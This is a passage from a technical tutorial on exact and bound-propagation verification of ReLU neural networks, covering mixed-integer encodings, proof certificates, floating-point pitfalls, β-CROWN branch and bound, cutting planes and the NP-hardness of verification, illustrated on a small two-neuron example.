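If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The third inequality becomes h ≤ u, which has no effect because z never exceeds u. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which is always true. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

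A stable neuron needs no such variable. The program uses the constraint h = z if l ≥ 0 and h = 0 if u ≤ 0.

In the small network, both pre-activations range from −2 to 2 over the box. With l = −2 and u = 2, the encoding is

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, h₁ ≤ 2a₁, h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − a₁),

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≤ 2a₂, h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 2(1 − a₂),

together with the limits of the box and s = c − h₁ − h₂. The solver minimises s. Each choice of a₁ and a₂ leaves an ordinary linear program on one of the four triangles:

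| a₁ | a₂ | What the inequalities require | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | h₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | h₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, h₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | Top |
| 0 | 1 | h₁ = 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | Bottom |
| 0 | 0 | h₁ = h₂ = 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | Left |

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that assignments and activation patterns correspond in this way in networks of any size, provided that l and u are valid limits. If a program wrongly used u = 0.9 for both neurons, it would calculate an upper limit of 1.8 for h₁ + h₂. With c = 1.9, it would then report as proven that every input belongs to class A, although the score at (1, 0) is −0.1.

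### Why tight limits matter

Valid limits can still be too wide. The encoding remains correct, but the solver has more work to do. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a single linear program. The constraints on z and h then describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose upper edge is

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

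This linear program gives a lower bound on the score. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the search ends. If not, the solver sets one of the a's to 0 and then to 1, and bounds the score in each case.

For the small network with l = −2 and u = 2, the upper edges are h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2. Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, so with c = 2.5 the score is at least −0.5, which is not enough for a proof. Setting a₁ = 0 raises the bound to 0.5, which proves that case, but the case a₁ = 1 needs one more split. If l and u were −10 and 10 instead, the starting bound would be −8.5, and setting a₁ = 0 would raise it only to −3.5. The solver would then have to try all four combinations.

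In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) find limits on each pre-activation in stages. They first use interval arithmetic, which adds up the extreme values of each term separately. This is fast, but the limits can be loose because two terms may never reach their extremes at the same input. In the small network it gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4, while the true maximum is 2. If the sign of a pre-activation is still unclear, they solve linear programs for tighter limits. They stop once the limits show that the neuron is always on or always off, because tighter limits would not improve the encoding.

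They measured the effect of these choices on a network with 4,804 ReLU neurons that recognises handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. The table shows the average time per image in seconds.

| Version | Finding limits | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Linear programs for every limit, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
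| Limits for all possible images, not only those in the box | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
| Symmetric limits, with the larger of −l and u on both sides | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

(The third row leaves out about an hour of preparation, which the program only has to do once for all images.)

The limits matter so much because they determine how many neurons need a 0/1 variable. In this network, only 121 of the 4,804 neurons were possibly unstable for an average image. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546, and its queries took 136 seconds on average. The network in the table was trained in a way that makes such proofs easier, so its 3.52 seconds is not typical.

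Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for this network. They found a counterexample for 4.38% and proved the rest robust. A strong gradient-based attack had found counterexamples for only 4.11%. Their largest network had more than 100,000 ReLU neurons. At finding the smallest change that alters a prediction, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It ran on Gurobi, which had timed out on most of the ACAS Xu queries. The tasks were different, but the encoding and its limits probably explain much of Gurobi's earlier failure.

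### Checking a proof

Unlike a counterexample, a "proved" answer depends on every step of a long search by a complicated program, which may have bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes verifiers as too complex to verify in practice. Instead, a verifier can output a proof that a small separate program can check.

The proof is a tree that copies the solver's case splits. At each leaf, the remaining constraints are linear and contradict each other. Farkas' lemma says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are non-negative multipliers for which the weighted sum of the inequalities cancels every variable and leaves a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1. These multipliers, called a Farkas certificate, are a short proof of the contradiction, and the solver obtains them as a by-product of solving the linear program.

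For the small network with c = 2.5, a counterexample needs s ≤ 0, or −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −2.5. The tree has the three cases found earlier:

| Leaf | Inequalities to add up |
|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | h₁ ≤ 0; h₂ ≤ 2; −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −2.5 |
| Both on | h₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0; h₂ − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0; x₁ ≤ 1 (twice); −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −2.5 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | h₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0; h₂ ≤ 0; x₁ ≤ 1; x₂ ≤ 1; −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −2.5 |

In each row the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5. Every multiplier is 1 except the one for x₁ ≤ 1 in the second row, which is 2.

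The proof has to justify the limit h₂ ≤ 2 as a lemma because it is not one of the original constraints. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives z₂ ≤ 2, and a rule about ReLUs then gives h₂ ≤ 2. The checker verifies each lemma and leaf and confirms that every split covers both states of a neuron.

The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers. Gokavarapu suggests running the solver with ordinary rounded numbers and then exporting the multipliers as fractions. A checker using exact fractions tests whether all multipliers are non-negative, the variables cancel completely and the remaining constant is negative. If rounding has spoiled the multipliers, the checker rejects them. Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many inequalities the solver has collected. The small network has four variables here (x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂),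 and the last row of the table uses the maximum of five multipliers.

Each leaf has a short certificate, but a proof may have many leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and hence the proof size, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a total of over 1.46 million leaves. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the leaves, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

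Many of the lemmas in such proofs are unnecessary, because Marabou records each new limit when it derives it, before it is clear whether any leaf will use it. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from each leaf and deletes the lemmas that no certificate depends on. If Marabou had also derived h₁ ≤ 2 in the example, the method would delete that lemma because no leaf uses it. The method then looks for contradictions that would still hold with looser limits. Suppose the solver had started with the limit h₂ ≤ 2.3. Using that limit instead of h₂ ≤ 2, the first leaf would give 0 ≤ −0.2, which is still false, so the lemma h₂ ≤ 2 would also be unnecessary.

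The table gives averages per query for three of the six sets of networks, before and after both kinds of deletion. Proof size is the number of certificates, counting lemmas and leaves. Checking times are for proved properties only.

| Networks | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 s → 295 s | 66 s → 7.8 s |
| Handwritten digits, seven layers of 250 neurons | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 s → 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
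| Wine types, with other piecewise-linear functions besides ReLU | 55,343 → 34,853 | 61 s → 60 s | 2.7 s → 1.9 s |

For the digit network, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Memory was the greater problem for ACAS Xu. Minimisation reduced the number of queries on which Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory from 57 to 11, out of 180, and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 104. The averages include only queries that every version solved, so they leave out the hardest ones.

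Proofs are also useful during the search, where *PICID* (2025) uses them to learn which combinations of neuron states the solver can rule out from then on.

Checkers can have bugs too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs as the first certified one for neural network verification. Certifying the checker was feasible because it only has to apply Farkas' lemma and follow the proof tree. A larger gap is that Isac and colleagues do not yet cover the bound propagation that many verifiers rely on for speed. A proof that covered it would have to justify every relaxation.

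### Exact for real numbers

All these methods are exact only for the network as a function on real numbers. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so rounding can affect both the verifier and the deployed network.

Reluplex may need millions of pivots for a large network. Katz and colleagues use floating-point numbers because exact fractions would usually make Reluplex at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots, their program measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations from the original ones if the error is above 10⁻⁶. They say that this does not guarantee soundness. If a checker that uses exact arithmetic confirms a proof of the result, the solver's rounding error is no longer a reason to doubt it.

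An exact certificate does not help with rounding in the deployed network. In the small network with c = 2.00000001, the lowest score over the box is 0.00000001, so the property holds and a verifier can prove it with an exact certificate. But if the deployed program uses single precision, a common format in which neighbouring numbers just above 2 are about 0.00000024 apart, it stores c as 2. It then calculates a score of exactly 0 at (1, 0) and assigns that input to class B.

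Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show that an attacker can find such failures systematically. They used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier on image classifiers trained to be robust. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just accepts it as robust.
2. Ask the verifier for the image in the box that comes closest to changing the class.
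3. Make tiny random changes to this image, staying inside the box, until the actual program assigns it to another class.

The result is an image that the verifier had declared impossible. The tiny changes work because they alter the rounding errors, even when no neuron switches on or off. Programs that calculate the same layer in a different order also round differently, so Jia and Rinard had to search separately for each of the five implementations they studied, on ordinary processors and graphics cards. (The 2025 verification competition also ran into hardware-dependent counterexamples, along with plainly wrong answers.)

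This attack requires choosing an image with almost no margin. If the lowest score in the box is well above any possible rounding error, rounding cannot change the class. But users cannot tell how large the margin is from a result of "proved" alone, and every continuous network that is robust at some input and does not assign every input to the same class has inputs with a tiny margin. An attacker who can also choose the weights has an easier task. Jia and Rinard built networks for which CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gives wrong results. This could matter to an organisation that accepts outsiders' networks if the networks pass verification.

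Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc patches and parameter tuning as remedies and see two solutions instead. The first is to model floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the deployed program, either exactly or with safe upper bounds on the error. Some incomplete verifiers already include such bounds for simple ways of calculating a layer, but faster, more complicated methods are harder to cover. The second is to use quantised networks, which calculate with integers and so avoid floating-point error. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou has already verified such networks, with additional constraints for rounding and for clipping values to the allowed range. In 2025, Isac and colleagues still described modelling a specific implementation of an ordinary network as an open challenge.

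## Bounding many regions at once and splitting where needed

Exact solvers work through a query case by case and solve linear programs for each one. Today's leading verifiers start with a single quickly computed bound that covers every activation region in the box. They split the query into cases only if this bound is too loose, and they bound each case the same way.

In the small network with c = 2.5, the lowest score over the box is 0.5, so any lower bound above 0 is enough for a proof.

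### Intervals and triangles

Interval bound propagation is the method that requires the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. A pre-activation is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. If the pre-activation lies between l and u, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

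In the small network, these limits allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 4, so they prove only that the score is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

The triangle relaxation, which mixed-integer solvers also start from, raises the bound for the small network to −0.5 because it ties each output to its pre-activation. But finding the bound requires solving a linear program with variables for every neuron. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that such programs are slow to solve for large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors.

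### Propagating lines backwards

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) avoid the linear program by keeping only one line above each unstable ReLU and one below it:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The program then works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU by one of its two lines. Suppose it has already established that

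f(x) ≥ Aᵢhᵢ + dᵢ,

where hᵢ holds the outputs of hidden layer i, Aᵢ is a row of weights and dᵢ is a constant. For the last hidden layer, these are simply the output layer's own weights and bias. If a neuron's weight a in this row is positive, a low output makes f low, so the program needs the lower line. If a is negative, it needs the upper line. The table shows what each neuron contributes to a diagonal matrix Dᵢ and to a constant eᵢ, which is the sum of the last column.

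| Neuron | Entry in Dᵢ | Contribution to eᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, a ≥ 0 | α | 0 |
| Unstable, a < 0 | u/(u − l) | −a·u·l/(u − l) |

Substituting zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ gives the same kind of bound one layer earlier:

Aᵢ₋₁ = AᵢDᵢWᵢ, dᵢ₋₁ = dᵢ + eᵢ + AᵢDᵢbᵢ.

After the first hidden layer, the bound is a linear function of the input, A₀x + d₀. This function reaches its minimum over the box when each input with a positive weight is at its lowest value and each input with a negative weight is at its highest.

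If every neuron is stable, the matrices Dᵢ contain only ones and zeros, and A₀x + d₀ is exactly the network's affine map on the region. For unstable neurons, the entries in Dᵢ are instead numbers between 0 and 1, chosen so that one linear function lies below the network on all the regions.

For the small network, the starting row is (−1, −1) and the constant is 2.5. Both neurons are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2. Their weights are negative, so each has the entry 1/2 in D₁ and contributes −1 to e₁. The new row is (−1, 0) and the constant is 0.5. A single backward pass therefore gives s ≥ 0.5 − x₁, which is at least −0.5 over the box, the same bound as the linear program gives.

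The method needs the limits l and u of every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It finds them layer by layer, treating each pre-activation as if it were the output. The third neuron that Hinz and van de Geer added, with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1, shows how the errors accumulate:

| Method | Lower bound on s | Range of the third neuron's pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | −1 to 3 |
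| Backward propagation | −0.5 | −1 to 2 |
| Truth | 0.5 | −1 to 1 |

A program that uses an upper limit of 2 instead of 1 draws a higher upper line for the third neuron, which also loosens the next layer's bounds.

### What alpha and beta do

CROWN originally chose each slope α by a simple rule, based on whether the neuron's range lies mostly above or mostly below 0. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the highest lower bound. Bounding the small network's score doesn't require lower lines, but bounding h₁ + h₂ − x₁ from below does. With both slopes at 0, the linear bound is −x₁, and with both at 1, it is x₁. Each has a minimum of −1 over the box. With both at 1/2, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is the true minimum.

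The search uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop after a few steps without losing soundness.

Another difficulty is that splitting on a neuron may not tighten the other bounds, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out. When a case fixes a neuron as on, the program can replace the neuron's two lines with the exact rule h = z, but it still minimises over the whole box, including inputs where the neuron is off.

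Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on h₁ + h₂ for the case where both neurons are on. The sum is then 2x₁, and its minimum over the box is −2. This minimum occurs at x₁ = −1, where the neurons are not both on. β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. If the case requires z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from the quantity it is bounding. This can only lower the quantity at inputs that belong to the case, so the result is still a valid lower bound for the case. At other inputs z is negative, so subtracting βz raises the quantity. With both multipliers at 1, the quantity becomes 2x₁ − z₁ − z₂ = 0, and the bound rises from −2 to 0, the true minimum for this case.

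In the recursion, the product AᵢDᵢ becomes AᵢDᵢ + βᵢSᵢ, where βᵢ is the row of multipliers for layer i and Sᵢ is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a neuron fixed as on, +1 for one fixed as off and 0 for one without a split. Gradient ascent improves α and β together. Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with triangle and split constraints when both use the same limits l and u. The verifier can also optimise those limits, each with its own slopes and multipliers, which can give a better bound than the linear program's.

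The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. When the first two neurons are off, the pre-activation of Hinz and van de Geer's third neuron is −1. In the case that also requires the third neuron to be on, subtracting β times this pre-activation adds β to the bound. The bound rises without limit as β grows, which can happen only if the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect empty cases, so a verifier that uses it also needs a linear solver to be complete.

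### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines these bounds with case splits:

1. Start a list of open cases that contains only the original query.
2. Take a case from the list, or a whole batch of cases on a graphics processor, and compute a lower bound on the score.
3. If the bound is above 0, the case is settled.
4. If not, test some inputs. If one has a score of 0 or less, return it as a counterexample and stop.
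5. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron that the case hasn't fixed yet. Add one case where it is on and one where it is off to the list.
6. If the list is empty, the property is proved.

For the small network, the search looks like this:

| Case | Linear bound on s | Minimum over the box | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split on neuron 1 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 | settled |
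| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split on neuron 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | settled |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | settled |

The settled cases are the same three as in the Reluplex proof. Multipliers are unnecessary here because each linear bound reaches its minimum within its own case.

If a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is affine on it, and the best multipliers give the exact minimum. If that minimum is 0 or less, the input that attains it is a counterexample, so the method is complete. If time runs out earlier, the lowest bound among the remaining leaves is a valid lower bound for the whole query.

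Wang and colleagues compared several complete verifiers on 100 robustness queries about a small image classifier, with a time limit of one hour per query. These three differ mainly in how they compute bounds:

| Bounds | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |

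β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many cases as the linear solver in a tenth of the time. The linear solver ran on an ordinary processor and the other two on graphics processors, so part of the gain comes from the hardware, but bound propagation is what makes it possible to use that hardware.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split a query by cutting the range of one input in half. Each half is still a box, so the usual bounds apply without multipliers. For the small network with c = 2.5, this works as well as splitting on neurons. Cutting at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5 gives three boxes with lower bounds of about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1.

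Cutting inputs takes more work when the margin is smaller. With c = 2.01, repeatedly halving the box next to the right edge takes nine boxes, the last 1/128 wide, while splitting on neurons still takes three leaves. With c = 2, the score never falls below 0, but halving can never prove this because the box at the corner (1, 1), however small, still contains inputs on both sides of the line where neuron 2 switches.

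Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, describe the same problem in a two-neuron network that computes max(x, y) for inputs between 0 and 1. Repeatedly halving the range of x never proves that the output is at most 1, but a single cut along x = y does. Their tool therefore cuts the input space along the hyperplane where a neuron switches on or off. For neurons in later layers, the tool has only linear bounds on the pre-activation, so a cut can produce three parts, where the neuron is certainly on, certainly off or still undetermined. On the ACAS Xu networks, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older verifier that halves input ranges.

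Input splitting is still useful when there are few inputs. Halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network gives only 32 boxes. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban prefer neuron splits for networks with that many. According to the team descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reprint, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ones, and another tool, CORA, splits both at once.

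### Choosing the neuron

A bad split early in the search doubles the work without making either half much easier. BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates from the known limits and weights how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates only to shortlist splits, then computes the bounds each one would produce and keeps the best split. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced β-CROWN's average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

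In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead instead of one. Because this takes longer, they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a choice affects the most cases. In Marabou, they score a trial split as pq/(p + q + 1), where p and q are the numbers of neurons that become stable on each side. A split that stabilizes five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8.

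The trials can also permanently fix the state of other neurons. If neuron 7 is always on both when neuron 3 is on and when neuron 3 is off, then neuron 7 is always on, whichever split the program chooses. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can loosen a bound after the limits tighten.

On one set of 235 queries, lookahead raised the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47, though with several other lookahead settings it solved only 36. On the networks for handwritten digits, the results ranged from three fewer solved queries to eleven more, out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead made queries that needed splitting 15% to 24% faster on average and allowed the verifier to solve two more of them. Lookahead can also slow down easy queries. One took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of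 538.

### Relaxing neurons together

Better slopes and multipliers cannot raise the small network's first bound above −0.5. For given limits l and u, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately can be tighter. This restriction is called the convex relaxation barrier.

At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1. Each triangle then allows an output of up to 1.5, so h₁ + h₂ can reach 3, although it is really 2. The two triangles together say that

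h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2.

A multi-neuron relaxation looks for a better constant by considering both neurons at once. The difference h₁ + h₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 equals x₁ in the right-hand triangle of the input square, x₂ in the top one, −x₂ in the bottom one and −x₁ in the left-hand one. It is never more than 1, so

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1.

The score is therefore at least 1.5 − x₁, which is at least 0.5 over the box. The new inequality gives the exact answer without any splits in the main search.

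A large network has too many groups of neurons to treat all of them this way, so multi-neuron verifiers treat only a selection. Wang and colleagues compared two such verifiers, kPoly and PRIMA, with CROWN/DeepPoly and with β-CROWN plus neuron splits. The table shows the share of 1,000 images that each method proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column shows the share for which an attack found no counterexample.

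| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 15.8% (3 s) | 34.7% (477 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
| Digits, large | 71.1% (21 s) | 73.6% (40 s) | 77.5% (11 s) | 79.3% (3 s) | 80.4% |
| Colour photos, large | 42.1% (43 s) | 45.9% (346 s) | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15 s) | 55.0% |

Multi-neuron relaxations recovered much of what the single-neuron bounds had lost, especially on the first network, but many quick splits with weaker bounds recovered even more.

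Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, combine the two approaches. Before the search starts, their version of Marabou picks two or three neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from rules for choosing splits, and computes joint bounds for only these neurons. To find the constant in a joint bound, it tries every combination of on and off for the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest result, much like the four triangles above. The rest of the network stays relaxed to keep the work manageable. In their worked example, the joint bounds raise a lower bound from −0.15 to 0.1, which is enough for a proof.

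This partial version solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 for ordinary Marabou and 94 for a full version that computed joint bounds for nearly all neurons. About two thirds of the 99 additional solutions came from a single network, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98. The tested networks used other functions alongside or instead of plain ReLU, such as a variant with a small slope on the negative side, so the gain on ordinary ReLU networks may differ. The full version did better on one set of 36 queries, solving all of them, compared with 29 for the partial version and 10 for ordinary Marabou.

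### Cuts and learned conflicts

A joint bound is one kind of cutting plane, or cut. A cut is an extra linear inequality that holds for everything the network can do but excludes some behaviours that only the relaxation allows. Mixed-integer solvers rely heavily on cuts, which can involve neurons from any layer and the 0–1 variables a that indicate whether a neuron is on.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use any such cut in bound propagation. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split. A mixed-integer solver with its own splitting turned off produces the cuts on CPUs, while branch and bound runs on a GPU. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it proved twice as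 many properties as the best tool of the 2021 competition.

For large networks, the mixed-integer solver may not find any cuts before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, a method that derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead. Suppose the search has proved that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both off. The inequality a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 expresses this and is valid in every other case too. Unlike an ordinary cut, it also removes true behaviours of the network, but only ones that the verifier has already proved harmless.

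Such a cut does not help in the rest of the same search tree, because every other open case already differs from the settled one in at least one split. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping neurons that contributed little to the proof. If the bound is still positive with only neuron 3 fixed as off, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, which excludes many more cases. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search and combines their cuts.

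The second idea works well on the small network. A tree that splits first on neuron 1 immediately settles the case where that neuron is off, which gives the cut a₁ ≥ 1. A tree that splits first on neuron 2 likewise gives a₂ ≥ 1. Together the two cuts leave only the right-hand triangle, where the score is at least 0.5. This completes the proof without a second split in either tree.

NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) present in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, stores the same information as the logical rule "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on". SAT solvers have long used such learned conflicts. If the search later turns neuron 1 off, the rule turns neuron 3 on without a new bound or a split. NeuralSAT also restarts the search occasionally and keeps its learned rules, so they also apply when the new search tree has different splits. Elsaleh and colleagues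 apply the rules to each case after computing the usual bounds, and don't store a conflict if a shorter one already covers it. A logical rule takes effect only once all but one of its neurons are fixed, whereas a cut can improve a bound while its neurons are still undecided.

### Clipping the box

Most bound-propagation verifiers compute the hidden neurons' bounds once at the start and reuse them in every subproblem, because recomputing them would take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens these bounds during the search, using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

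For the small network, the first backward pass gave the bound s ≥ 0.5 − x₁. The score is therefore positive wherever x₁ < 0.5, so the program can discard that part of the box and check only x₁ ≥ 0.5. On the remaining part, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of between −2 and 2, and a second pass gives s ≥ 0.1, which proves the property without any splits.

With more inputs, the remaining part is usually not a box. Relaxed clipping replaces that part with the smallest box containing it. For each input, it sets the others to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy and calculates the range of values that input can still take. It then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons on the smaller box. On one network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing all the bounds.

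Complete clipping keeps the exact shape and uses the inequalities directly when it tightens a neuron's limits. With one inequality, it needs only one multiplier and finds the exact best value by sorting a list of candidates. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, even when stopped after ten steps, took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy.

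The next table shows results for three sets of queries that α,β-CROWN handles by splitting inputs. Times are totals for the properties proved, and "relaxed" means the faster of two versions.

| Networks | Cases: no clipping → complete | Time without clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142 million → 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million → 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
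| Computer systems | 4.4 million → 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 52% to 96%, but on the last set it took longer than no clipping because each case required more work. Two of the hardest queries were stability properties of a simulated drone. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had no answer for either after three days, but with complete clipping it proved one in about 22 hours and the other in about 29.

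Clipping also works with neuron splits, and it can be combined with cuts. On four sets of queries about image classifiers, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues counted how many properties each combination proved:

| Method | oval22 | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 60 | 119 | 135 |
| With BICCOS cuts | 25 | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| With clipping | 22 | 63 | 126 | 140 |
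| With both | 27 | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Most that could be true | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

Cuts helped most on oval22, and clipping helped most on the two sets with the largest networks. Even with both, 37 of the CIFAR-100 queries that might be true remained unproved.

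## Why verification is expensive

Better bounds and splits have made verifiers much faster, but some queries will probably always take too long. A method that answered every query about ReLU networks quickly could also solve the logic problem 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or d". Each clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

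### Turning a formula into a network

The small network already encodes a formula, with two variables per clause instead of three. At the four corners of the box, x = 1 stands for "true" and x = −1 for "false". The output h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is 2 if both variables are true and 0 at the other corners, so neuron 1 is active exactly when the clause "not x₁ or not x₂" is violated. Neuron 2 is active exactly when "not x₁ or x₂" is violated. The score at a corner is c minus 2 for each violated clause. It equals c at the two corners with x₁ = −1, so setting x₁ to false satisfies the formula.

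For longer formulas it is easier to use 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The clause "a or not b or d" fails only if a = 0, b = 1 and d = 0. The neuron ReLU(b − a − d) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron for every clause, the network's first output is

y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause neurons).

It is 1 if the chosen values satisfy the formula, and 0 or less if they don't.

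A verifier searches a whole box, however, so it can also choose values between 0 and 1. If every variable is 1/2, every clause neuron outputs 0, and any formula would appear to be satisfiable. The network therefore needs a second gadget that forces each variable x to be 0 or 1:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them, with a peak of 1/2 in the middle. The second output y₂ is the sum of these terms over all variables. The query is whether the box contains an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Such an input exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

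A program can quickly translate a 3-SAT formula with v variables and m clauses into a network with a single hidden layer of m + 2v neurons, so a fast verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. Every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, can be translated into 3-SAT. Verification is therefore NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues introduced ReLU gadgets of this kind in the Reluplex paper.

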